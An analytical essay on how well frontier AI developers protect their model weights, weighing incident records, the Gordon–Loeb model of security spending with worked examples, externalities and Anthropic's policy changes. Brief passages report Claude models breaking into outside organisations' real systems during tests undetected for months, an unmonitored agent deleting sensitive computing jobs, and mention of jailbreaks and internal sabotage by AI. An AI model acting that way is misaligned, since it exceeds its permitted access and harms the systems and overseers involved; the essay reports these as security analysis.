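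Anthropic searched the stored conversations afterwards and found no clear malicious use. It also acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report. The February risk report, published while the filters were still off, had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. In it, the company said it expected periods without working filters to be rare. Anthropic presumably believed what it wrote, and any company's account of the security of its weights could be sincere and wrong in the same way.

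### Thefts that nobody noticed

Nobody has reported a theft of frontier weights, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely a company is to notice and disclose one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance that a state had stolen a given company's weights in the past two years seemed to be 20% before considering the lack of reports. If the company would notice and disclose nine thefts in ten, the lack of a report lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would notice and disclose only one in five, the lack of a report is very weak evidence and lowers the chance only to 17%.

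The events of 2026 suggest that nine in ten is too optimistic. During security tests that year, Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. The earliest case was in April and went undetected for about three months, as Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic. Anthropic began to look for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi therefore asks whether Anthropic would notice if something went badly wrong. Anthropic replies, in effect, that its internal security did not contribute to the cases it reported in July, because they took place in an outside firm's test environment that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's preventive security but a weaker defence of its monitoring, since it could have read the transcripts sooner.

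In another case, an AI agent that nobody was monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may leave nothing missing to alert them. But model weights are very large, and Anthropic limits and monitors the traffic leaving its sensitive systems, so it should have a better chance of noticing stolen weights than a misbehaving agent, though this monitoring would not detect secrets leaked in conversation.

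A state that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret. It could use the weights inside its own agencies for years, and outsiders might notice nothing except, perhaps, somewhat better hacking or faster research. Criminals are easier to spot because they usually have to sell what they steal. The lack of known thefts is therefore decent evidence that criminals haven't stolen frontier weights, but poor evidence that China or Russia haven't.

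### What the results show about spending

An SL3 rating alone doesn't show that a company spends too little. The company might instead have started too late, or the problem might be one that money can't yet solve. According to udn, the experts in the Financial Times story blamed cost, the need to stay competitive and a lack of government involvement.

A shortage of cash is the least plausible explanation for Anthropic, which had more than $130 billion in hand in June. Size alone also may not make a company more secure. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than twice Anthropic's, yet the two companies' security ratings were about the same. This is weak evidence, since nobody outside the companies knows how much either spent on security.

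Time also helps explain Anthropic's SL3 rating. Its workforce has more than doubled in a year and its computing is spreading over more sites and suppliers, so it has to secure more sites and more employees' access. Even with a generous budget, vetting staff, rebuilding systems and isolating clusters takes a while. If Anthropic had begun to spend exactly the right amount in April 2026, it might still have been at SL3 in December. It announced a training delay in November, partly to protect its weights, but the rating was published four days later, too soon for the delay to affect it.

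Whether money can solve the problem depends on the security level in question. No company deserves much blame for falling short of SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. Infeasibility doesn't excuse the missing part of SL3, where the main obstacle seems to be that controls on staff access hinder researchers. Rosen likewise stresses the slowdown in development at least as much as the price of equipment. A company that can afford the equipment may still refuse to slow its development, and that seems to be largely why insider protection is missing.

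The incident record is an even worse guide to spending than the rating, because better security can make a company's record look worse. A company that pays for more monitoring will find more breaches, and if it publishes them, it will look careless beside a company that does neither. Anthropic's two risk reports contain more embarrassing detail than OpenAI's and Google's public statements about the December story, yet thezvi felt somewhat better about Anthropic after reading the August report, having expected mistakes at least as bad. Investors or donors who judged companies by the number of incidents they report would reward companies that don't look for breaches.

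## How much security does a company's own interest justify?

A frontier AI developer that cared only about profit would still have good reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on security, as sceptics of outside investment point out. The exact amount depends on what the company would lose if its models were stolen. That loss is probably far less than the models are worth, because the company would still have them.

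### The case for leaving it to the companies

A frontier developer rents much of its computing, so its investors are mostly paying for its models and its ability to make better ones. CBS News put Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. Nova DasSarma, who was then responsible for computer security at Anthropic, gave an interview in 2022 to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. She called model weights an incredibly expensive asset for their size, and so an appealing target. In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours wrote that a business that has spent $100 million on a product presumably doesn't want anyone to steal it and put it online for free.

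DasSarma thought this kind of incentive had worked before. Once trade moved online and large sums were at risk, companies had a strong motive to write software that was harder to break into. But she said that at the banks she had dealt with in an earlier job, many people cared more about the bottom line than about any security beyond what the rules required.

A theft could also reduce a company's sales and damage public trust in it. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, even another company's, could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). An incident involving a company's own AI could hurt it even more.

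No donor or regulator knows a company's systems as well as the company does. Its engineers can see which servers hold the weights, who needs access to them and how much a new control would slow research. DasSarma said that the more attackers a company tries to keep out, the harder its systems are to use, and that the most secure system is one that nobody turns on. An outsider who pushed for the wrong controls could waste a lot of researchers' time.

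Money isn't the obstacle either, at least at Anthropic, which can hire security engineers without a grant. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, points out that in June 2026 the company still had most of the $141.1 billion it had raised.

Whether there are enough good security engineers is more debatable. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser expected a shortage of security experts focused on global catastrophes, and thought some of the problems those experts would work on would be neglected by default. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, which had been trying to find such an expert since February 2018 without success. A commenter who had hired security consultants said that it was hard, but no harder than most hiring, and that about $200 an hour would probably buy competent help with securing cloud servers. The answer was that Open Philanthropy wanted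 someone who could think through unusual threats, including attacks by states.

The sceptics' case is still fairly strong after that exchange. Open Philanthropy had trouble partly because it couldn't offer the prestige or the large teams that a technology company could, and a frontier developer in 2026 can offer both. In his 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that Anthropic's security team, already a few dozen people, was due to double soon.

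Some people who favour light regulation say, according to Arnold, that AI companies already want to prevent Chinese domination and technical disasters, which gives them reasons beyond profit to be careful. Anthropic's founders are unusually free to act on such reasons. According to thezvi, they together control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't easily stop them from spending more on security than profit alone would justify.

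If all this is right, outsiders should expect the companies to do most of the worthwhile spending anyway. A donor who paid for a better login system at Anthropic, for example, would be funding something the company was going to buy soon. Arnold rejects this conclusion because he thinks no commercial company can hold off a determined state by itself. But a sceptic could agree with him about what companies can achieve and still believe that they spend as much as makes sense.

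### The Gordon–Loeb model

"Strong incentives" could mean $50 million a year or $5 billion. The best-known method for working out an amount comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, and Active Cyber (2026) describes it as a widely applied benchmark. It uses four quantities:

- v is the chance that a theft succeeds if the company adds nothing to its present defences.
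- L is what the theft would cost the company.
- z is the extra money it spends on security.
- S(z, v) is the chance of theft that remains once it has spent z.

(In the original paper, L also takes account of the chance that nobody attacks at all. States and criminals surely do try to rob the leading AI companies, so it is simplest to treat an attack as certain.)

The company chooses z to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

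S(z, v)L + z

The first part is the expected loss from theft, and the second is the cost of preventing it. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of theft by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of spending lowers it to zero. The best z for the company, called the private optimum, is therefore the point where the next dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

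The answer depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb tried two broad families of formula, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how much protection a given amount of money buys. In both families, the best z is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing more. It is often much less. For example, when β is 1 in the first family, the best z never exceeds 25% of vL.

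The 37% is a share of the expected loss, which is much smaller than the value of the asset being protected. If a theft would cost a company $50 billion and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $5 billion and the company should spend at most about $1.8 billion.

Other researchers have found cases where worthwhile spending can exceed the limit. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a formula that meets all of the original conditions but makes it worthwhile to spend up to half of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition about smoothness raises that share to nearly 100%. For example, suppose $4.9 billion would eliminate a $5 billion expected loss, with each dollar removing an equal share of it. Every dollar would then save slightly more than a dollar, so the company should spend the whole $4.9 billion.

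Hausken had earlier found exceptions by departing further from the original assumptions, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% result to a large range of formulas. The figure is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb where returns diminish steadily, but a poor one where a defence works only once it is finished.

Some of the defences that matter most to AI companies are useless until they are complete. For example, a half-finished isolated network doesn't isolate anything. Gordon and Loeb state that their model assumes new security measures have no fixed costs, so it fits these defences poorly. If a company had to pay $1 billion before a measure did any good, it might rationally buy the whole measure or none of it, and a small change in its estimate of L could change which it chose.

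Under the second family of formulas, the best amount to spend first rises as information gets more vulnerable and then falls, because very exposed information costs too much to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical cases, spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. They give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its divisions, where the news can get out through so many employees and business contacts that even mild secrecy may not be worth the price. Algorithmic secrets look rather similar, with 44 known routes by which they can leak. A company that followed its own interest might therefore guard its weights carefully but let many of its research ideas leak.

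### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen this year unless it spends more on security, and a theft would cost it $50 billion. Spending another z billion dollars lowers the probability of theft from v = 10% to S = v/(1 + 5z). This formula belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first family, with α = 5 and β = 1. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real company.

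The company wants to minimise

0.1 × 50/(1 + 5z) + z = 5/(1 + 5z) + z

At the lowest point, a small increase in z no longer changes the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

25/(1 + 5z)² = 1

so 1 + 5z = 5, and z = 0.8. The company should spend $800 million, which cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 2%. That is 16% of the $5 billion expected loss, well below the 37% limit. The table shows what happens if it spends more or less.

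| Extra spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $5.00 billion | $5.00 billion |
| $0.2 billion | 5% | $2.50 billion | $2.70 billion |
| $0.4 billion | 3.3% | $1.67 billion | $2.07 billion |
| **$0.8 billion** | **2%** | **$1.00 billion** | **$1.80 billion** |
| $1.2 billion | 1.4% | $0.71 billion | $1.91 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.9% | $0.45 billion | $2.45 billion |

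In the table, the first $200 million of spending halves the risk, but the last $800 million barely changes it. Small mistakes near the optimum also cost little. A company that spent $1.2 billion would be only $110 million worse off than one that spent the optimal amount, so a cautious board could go well past the optimum without upsetting its shareholders much.

If a theft would cost the company $8 billion instead of $50 billion, the same algebra gives 1 + 5z = 2, so the company should spend $200 million and accept a 5% chance of theft. Reducing the loss by 84% reduces the optimal spending by 75%. If a theft would cost $2 billion or less, the company shouldn't spend anything extra.

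The 5 in the formula, which reflects how much protection money buys, matters as much as the loss does. If money bought only a tenth as much protection, which is plausible against a leading intelligence agency, the formula would be S = v/(1 + 0.5z). With a $50 billion loss, the company should then spend about $1.2 billion, and the chance of theft would still be 6.3%. It would be over three times as likely to lose its weights as in the first case, despite spending more and choosing the best amount for its own interests. With an $8 billion loss, it shouldn't spend anything extra, because even the first dollar would reduce its expected loss by only 40 cents.

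The earlier estimate of Anthropic's spending, $0.2 billion to $2.4 billion a year, includes both the $200 million and the $800 million answers. This mildly supports the sceptics, but the estimate and the formula's answers are too rough to prove much. The formula's z is also meant to cover every cost of security, including slower research, and it counts only what the company adds to its existing defences. A six-week delay that put off $0.8 billion of sales could account for much of the optimum before the company bought any equipment.

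### What would a theft cost the company?

The answer now depends on L, the company's loss from a breach. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, notes that the model can cover algorithms and intellectual property as well as customer records. *Investing in Cybersecurity* counts the cost of finding and repairing a breach, the revenue lost through a damaged reputation, and lawsuits. For an AI company, the main losses would come from a smaller lead over competitors, departing customers, legal liability and a lower share price.

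When someone copies a model's weights, the company loses only the extra profit it would have made as the sole owner. Unlike the owner of a stolen car, it still has what it paid for, and the model works as well as it did before. So the $100 million that the model cost to make in 80,000 Hours' example is the wrong figure to put into the formula.

The size of that extra profit depends first on how long a lead lasts. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that leads on AI benchmarks have a half-life of six to 12 months. This is an analyst's judgement, but it fits what others say. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said that Anthropic's position at the front could be short-lived, partly because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

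If being ahead currently earns a company an extra $10 billion a year, and that advantage halves every six months, the remaining extra profit totals about $7 billion. If it halves every 12 months, the total is about $14 billion. A theft can't reduce the profit from the current lead by more than this total, and will usually reduce it by less, because the thief needs time to set up the model and find users.

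Defences that only slow a thief down are therefore worth something to the company, although the formula treats theft as a yes-or-no event. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that if the theft takes a few extra months, the company may have a better system by then. With a six-month half-life, a six-month delay would halve the lead the company loses.

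A thief with continuing access is a much bigger problem than one who steals once. In her interview, DasSarma discussed the hackers who took chip designs from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in early 2022. She doubted that a buyer without continuing access could do much with the files, because Nvidia would have moved on to newer chips by the time the buyer had made anything. A spy who copied every new Claude model as it finished training would always be up to date, and the advantage of being first would shrink with each generation.

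Unpublished research may matter more to a company's future lead than any one model. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The methods for doing that would be worth far more to a competitor than this year's weights. According to a Romanian report by TechRider, Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code, and that people are surely trying to steal them and may be succeeding. Anthropic's computing bill has since grown so much that $100 million now looks low. At about $40 billion a year, a trick that saved 5% of computing would be worth $2 billion a year. But after a theft the company would keep that saving and lose only its exclusive use of the trick.

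### Would the customers leave?

A thief can take a company's customers only by offering them something they would buy. Most large American and European companies couldn't openly use a stolen model, and their usual suppliers wouldn't sell it to them. In the interview, DasSarma agreed with the host, Rob Wiblin, that a respectable American rival such as Microsoft had little use for stolen weights, because it would rather catch up by hiring people than risk legal trouble. An intelligence agency that stole a model probably wouldn't use it to compete for customers.

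The main commercial danger is that a foreign company gets the stolen model from its government, or that an anonymous thief posts the weights online. Either could lead to cheap copies in countries where courts don't protect American intellectual property. This would hurt the developer, but the copies would compete mainly for customers who care a lot about price and little about the law.

PitchBook also thinks that customers find it hard to switch. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deeply into the way they write and check software. Neither a competitor with an equally good model nor a thief who stole Anthropic's could reproduce that or the support that comes with it. There is a little evidence for this from the third quarter of 2026, when thezvi judged Anthropic's models to be weaker than usual compared with its rivals', yet its revenue rose 45% in three months.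 But demand for AI was growing very fast at the time, so customers may have been less loyal than this suggests.

Competitors can also copy much of what a model does through distillation, without access to the weights. Illicit distillation was one of seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic reported for December 2025 to August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. One case involved Anthropic's most capable class of models. A company's loss from a theft of the weights is only the damage beyond what distillation would have done. If better controls make distillation harder, that part of L will grow.

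The loss from damaged trust is harder to estimate. A customer who hears that hackers took the weights might reasonably wonder whether they took its data too, even if the two are on separate systems. Banks and hospitals could pause their contracts for a few months while they investigated. If customers responsible for 5% of Anthropic's revenue left for a year, it would lose about $3.4 billion in sales at its third-quarter pace. It would lose less in profit, because it would no longer pay for the computing that served them.

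### Lawsuits and the share price

Anthropic has warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News. It is much less clear whether the company would be liable for harm caused with a stolen model. The victims would have to convince a court that the company had been careless, that its carelessness had let the thief in, and that it should pay for what a criminal or a foreign government did next. They would also have to show that the stolen model made a difference, which could be nearly impossible if the thief was an intelligence agency. Customers whose data had leaked in the same break-in would have a much simpler case. Legal liability therefore gives a company more reason to protect customer records than to protect model weights.

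The fall in the share price could be the largest loss. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 5% fall would be $50 billion, the loss in the first worked example. But shares fall mainly because investors expect lower profits, so adding this fall to the lost sales and lost lead would count most of the damage twice. A fall does some separate harm by making it more expensive to raise money and by upsetting employees paid partly in shares.

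Past cases suggest that investors may not react much. When Nvidia's hack became public, Wiblin, who owned shares in the company, checked the price and found it hadn't moved. DasSarma wasn't surprised, because turning designs into working chips takes factories and very skilled people. The case is therefore a better guide to how investors would react to the theft of research methods than to the theft of weights, which are easier to use.

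In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed more than 500,000 lines of source code for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. In June, Axios still thought the company might go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The leak didn't include model weights, so it shows only that investors can forgive an embarrassing mistake at a fast-growing company.

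### Which thefts does a company have reason to prevent?

The loss varies enormously depending on who the thief is. The table gives rough guesses for a company of Anthropic's size, assuming that its lead is worth the $7 billion to $14 billion worked out above and that a public leak would destroy half of that value.

| | Someone posts the weights online | A state copies them once and keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
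| Lost lead | $4 billion to $7 billion | Close to zero |
| Profit from customers who leave | $2 billion | Zero |
| Lawsuits, investigation and repairs | $2 billion | Zero, if nobody finds out |
| **Total** | **about $8 billion to $11 billion** | **Close to zero** |

The formula from the worked example justifies spending roughly $200 million to $270 million to protect against the public leak. It justifies no spending against the quiet theft by a state, because the loss is far below the $2 billion at which spending starts to pay. But no company can be sure that a state will keep quiet. If there were a one-in-five chance that the theft became public or that the state gave the model to its own companies, the expected loss would be around $2 billion, right at the threshold.

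The loss would rise from these figures to $50 billion only if something did lasting damage to the company. A spy with continuing access might do that by erasing the company's lead in every generation of models. A government might also do it by reacting to a theft with restrictions on what the company could build or sell. Both are plausible enough that a prudent board would give them some weight. A 10% chance that a leak would lead to $50 billion of lasting damage adds $5 billion to L.

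The pattern suggests that self-interest pushes companies hardest to guard against criminals, leakers and careless employees, who are also the people that spending works best against. It gives them much less reason to stop an intelligence agency, which does less commercial damage and costs far more to keep out. This roughly matches the protection described earlier, which stops most criminals but probably not determined states. Many defences work against both, so a company's efforts against criminals also make a state's job harder. The commercial case is weakest for defences needed only against states, such as specially designed hardware.

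Self-interest can also discourage a company from monitoring for theft. A company that discovers a quiet theft may have to tell its customers and investors, which turns a loss of almost nothing into one of billions. Discovering the theft does let the company shut out a spy who would otherwise return for the next model, but that is a weaker reason to monitor if managers think a single, unnoticed theft is the most likely kind.

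### Why the company stops at 2%

In the worked example, the company stops spending on security at $800 million. Another $200 million would cut the annual chance of theft from 2% to about 1.7%, which would save the company only $167 million in expected losses. Stopping there is a sensible decision by a well-run business that knows its systems, has plenty of cash and fully understands the risk. Even if every premise of the sceptics' argument is true, the company will still leave a 2% chance of theft each year, which comes to about 18% over ten years if nothing changes.

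DasSarma and Wiblin reached a similar view of Nvidia without using algebra. Wiblin said the company would have had to hide its designs so thoroughly that the disruption would have cost it more than the secrecy was worth. DasSarma thought such a firm would be wise to assume that someone will eventually steal information that valuable, even if it doesn't always happen.

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model to determine whether a remaining risk is acceptable to anyone outside the company. They exclude national and public assets, and losses too large for a company to weigh as a simple average. An $8 billion loss isn't too large in that sense for a company with Anthropic's cash, so the model is a fair guide to what Anthropic should spend for its own sake, and it gives a substantial sum. But L includes only the company's own losses, and a quiet theft by a foreign state, which costs the company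 almost nothing, could be the most harmful kind for other people.

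## Why might a company still spend too little?

A frontier AI developer can spend as much on security as its own interest justifies and still leave other people badly exposed. Many of the people a stolen model could hurt are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders, so the developer doesn't count their losses when deciding how much to spend. Economists call these losses externalities. The US Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities from cyber theft may lead private firms into "rational underinvestment", which can happen without anyone at the company being careless.

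Secrecy, competition, staff who dislike security controls, and defences that work only when complete can reduce spending further, though there is a reasonable counterargument to each of these explanations.

### Harm to outsiders

If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and used it to break into hospitals and power grids, the developer would lose almost nothing. The harm would fall on patients and people left without electricity. Most of the harm would also fall on others if a weapons programme used a stolen model to overcome a technical problem, or if an army used one to gain an advantage over its neighbours.

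The possible harm from hacking has grown quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of companies' internal models, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The essay rates Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as close in hacking ability to some of the best-resourced human attackers. It also says a similar jump in biology is plausible within a year, which could be worse because defences against disease take longer to build.

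Theft can also hurt outsiders by leaving less time for testing. A developer with a clear lead can slow down and test a dangerous model before going further, but that is much harder to justify if a rival or a hostile state has a copy.

Still, the harm from any one theft is very uncertain, and it could be fairly low. A thief who could have built or downloaded an equivalent model nine months later gains only nine months. A state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists. Some of the company's loss would also be somebody else's gain. If a leak forced Anthropic to cut its prices, its customers would save much of what it lost. So for a harmless model, a company might even spend more on secrecy than society would want. That seems unlikely for the most capable models of 2026, but it means that anyone who claims a theft would harm people outside the company has to show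 how.

### The worked example with everyone's losses

In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended their model of security spending to cover externalities by adding outsiders' losses to the company's own. They kept the formula for the chance of theft. Under the same assumptions, the limit of about 37% still holds, but it now applies to the combined expected loss. Counting outsiders therefore raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the loss that outsiders expect.

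The hypothetical developer from the private calculation faced a 10% chance of theft and a loss of $50 billion, and its best choice was to spend $800 million. Suppose that the theft would also cost outsiders $400 billion, for a total of $450 billion. Society then wants to minimise

0.1 × 450/(1 + 5z) + z = 45/(1 + 5z) + z

where z is again the extra spending in billions of dollars. Setting the derivative to zero gives

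225/(1 + 5z)² = 1

so 1 + 5z = 15, and z = 2.8. The social optimum is $2.8 billion, which cuts the chance of theft to 0.67%. The company stops at $0.8 billion and 2%, so a theft is three times as likely as it would be at the social optimum.

When the company stops spending more on security, another $100 million would save society about $820 million in expected losses. The company doesn't spend it because its own share of the savings would be about $90 million.

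This calculation assumes that the social loss is nine times the company's private loss, but nobody has measured that ratio. The table shows how the gap changes with the ratio if the private loss stays at $50 billion.

| Social loss as a multiple of private loss | Total loss from a theft | Best spending for society | Chance of theft at that spending | Expected yearly cost to society if the company stops at $0.8 billion |
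|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | $0.8 billion | 2% | None |
| 2 | $100 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.4% | $0.2 billion |
| 4 | $200 billion | $1.8 billion | 1% | $1 billion |
| **9** | **$450 billion** | **$2.8 billion** | **0.67%** | **$4 billion** |
| 25 | $1.25 trillion | $4.8 billion | 0.4% | $16 billion |
| 100 | $5 trillion | $9.8 billion | 0.2% | $81 billion |

With this formula, the best level of spending rises roughly with the square root of the loss, so a ninefold loss calls for only three and a half times the money. The cost of spending too little rises much faster. At a ratio of two, the company's selfish choice costs society $200 million a year, which is hardly enough to justify regulation. At a ratio of 25, it costs $16 billion a year. People who disagree about whether to intervene may therefore agree about the economics and differ only in how bad they think a theft would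 be.

The gap is wider against attackers who are hard to stop. If money bought a tenth as much protection, a company facing a $50 billion loss would spend about $1.2 billion, while society would want it to spend about $7.5 billion. If the company's own loss were only $8 billion and outsiders still stood to lose $400 billion, the company would spend nothing extra, while society would want about $7 billion. The second case is probably closer to reality for state attackers, whose thefts cost the developer little.

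A company can narrow the gap by choosing to count harm to outsiders. If the developer in the main example counted a tenth of that harm, it would treat a theft as a $90 billion loss, spend $1.1 billion on security and accept a 1.5% chance of theft. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest alongside profit. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that this balance could come under more pressure once such companies sell shares to the public.

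### Breaches that stay secret

Poor security can hurt a company's reputation only if people hear about the breach. Brundage points out that hackers might get into an AI company without the public finding out. The breach would harm users and national security, but the company would face no direct consequences.

Suppose $40 billion of the developer's $50 billion loss depends on the theft becoming public. If the developer expects one theft in four to become public, its expected loss per theft falls to $20 billion. It then spends about $430 million on security instead of $800 million, and the chance of theft rises from 2% to 3.2%. Outsiders' losses per theft don't fall, since a secret theft can hurt them just as much.

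A company might spend too little on security because it expects thefts to stay secret. Boards have good reasons not to count on this. Secret breaches can become public, as OpenAI's 2023 breach did a year later, and a company can't choose which thefts stay hidden. A spy who keeps coming back will also erode the company's lead, even if the public never finds out. These reasons are weaker when a spy takes one model and leaves.

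Bad publicity may not hurt a company much either. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in its next funding round, despite the source-code leak and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in between. Rapid revenue growth could have hidden real harm to the valuation, but executives watching would have learned that a company can survive embarrassing lapses.

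### Slower research while rivals advance

Much of what an AI company gives up for security is speed. Under strict controls, researchers must wait for approval before they run an experiment or install a tool. They can't take large amounts of data out of a secure cluster, and they can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues. The same controls also slow safety research, much of which needs wide access to the newest models.

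Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest over large language models. He argued that a company in that position can't accept a security measure that halves the speed of its research. If a company three months ahead halves its speed, it loses the whole lead in six months. Even a 5% slowdown sets it back 18 days a year, or a fifth of the lead. Most controls slow research by far less than half, so Brundage describes companies as tightening security bit by bit, as far as they think their position allows.

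Competition makes security cost a company more than it costs society. When security slows a developer down and a customer moves to a rival, the developer loses the sale but the rival gains it. Suppose every dollar spent on security also costs the developer a dollar in business that goes to rivals. The developer then minimises 5/(1 + 5z) + 2z, spends about $510 million and accepts a 2.8% chance of theft. The social optimum stays at $2.8 billion because the rivals' gains offset the developer's lost sales. If every developer had to adopt the same controls at once, each would avoid much of this loss.

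This reasoning assumes that it doesn't matter to society which developer leads. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a convenient argument, since any developer can believe it is the careful one. Where it is true, though, falling behind harms outsiders too, so the social optimum for that developer is lower than the formula gives.

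Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off acting together but nobody wants to go first. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more pessimistic. He led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy but speaks for himself in the post. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity, so the leaders can't expect them to show restraint in return. If he is right, setting a good example will achieve little, and only a law could get every company to pay for security.

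Companies do sometimes accept lost time. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights. But protection against states might require a far longer delay.

### Staff who don't want the controls

A company that imposed overly strict security could lose researchers to a nearby competitor or to another country. According to Brundage, employees complain even about fairly standard rules, such as using a company phone or two-factor authentication at every login. Having to leave electronics outside the office would annoy them much more. American companies also couldn't require government clearance for everyone, because many of the people they depend on are not US citizens.

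Money gives the researchers more freedom to leave. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reporting that about 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of $11 million each. People with that much money can probably find a more relaxed employer or stop working.

Culture also takes longer to change than equipment. If employees are used to open chat channels and gossip about unreleased models, they will keep asking for exceptions to new security rules. Each request may be reasonable, but granting many of them can undo the rules.

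Resistance can affect how a company spends its security budget as well as how large that budget is. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's focus on weights, and especially on limiting the traffic that leaves its systems, may have led it to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, meaning the many small improvements that would help against a wide range of attacks. It is easier to rally people around a prominent project with a public deadline than around many small repairs, and a larger budget would not by itself correct such neglect.

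Many employees at these companies worry about catastrophic risks, though, and may tolerate a lot of inconvenience if they see the reason for it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff what they need before designing the controls. This would probably prevent some of the exceptions. Good tools can also reduce the conflict. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many systems and is both easier and safer.

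### Protection that arrives in steps

Much protection against states, such as an isolated network, does little until it is complete, and the worked example leaves this out. Suppose a $3 billion programme of isolated networks and special hardware would cut the chance of a successful state theft from 10% to 2%, but half the money would cut it only to 9%. A theft would cost the company $20 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $420 billion. The full programme would reduce the company's expected loss by $1.6 billion, and half the programme would reduce it by $0.2 billion for $1.5 billion. Neither is worth the price to the company, so it does nothing extra, although the full programme would reduce society's expected loss by about $34 billion.

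Security gains that come in steps also fit poorly with yearly budgets. A security chief who asks for $600 million a year for five years will have little to show for it until the fifth. The work takes years partly because it involves rebuilding software, replacing suppliers and changing habits, and a company can't speed it up much by paying more at the end. Managers who wait until a model is clearly dangerous enough to need the protection will therefore start too late.

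Karnofsky describes this problem from inside Anthropic. The company's ASL-3 standard gave people a target they could work towards with some urgency. People understood the next standard, ASL-4, to mean protection from state programmes, and it felt "daunting and abstract". The company could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or it could improve security gradually and hope that it wouldn't need the higher standard soon.

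Gradual work is more useful than the $3 billion example suggests. Each improvement reduces the number of groups that could steal a model, and it matters whether three governments or thirty criminal gangs have a copy. Some steps towards SL4, the RAND level meant to stop ordinary state operations, are also small enough to take one at a time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic already allows only approved software to run, which is one of RAND's measures for SL4. Anthropic also limits outgoing traffic, but it does so in the network, while SL4 calls for limits built into hardware.

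### The insider exception of May 2025

Anthropic has changed its policy twice in ways that show how a company responds when its own security rules become expensive. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The safeguards required for more capable models included ASL-3 security.

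Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders excluded from Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. On that day Anthropic extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to "sophisticated insiders", whom its 2026 risk reports still leave out of scope. About a week later it announced that ASL-3 protections were in force.

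In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. The fuller changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. The standard was partly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get that help through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It also thought few employees were capable of stealing a model. The other danger that triggered the standard was an AI system sabotaging research from inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

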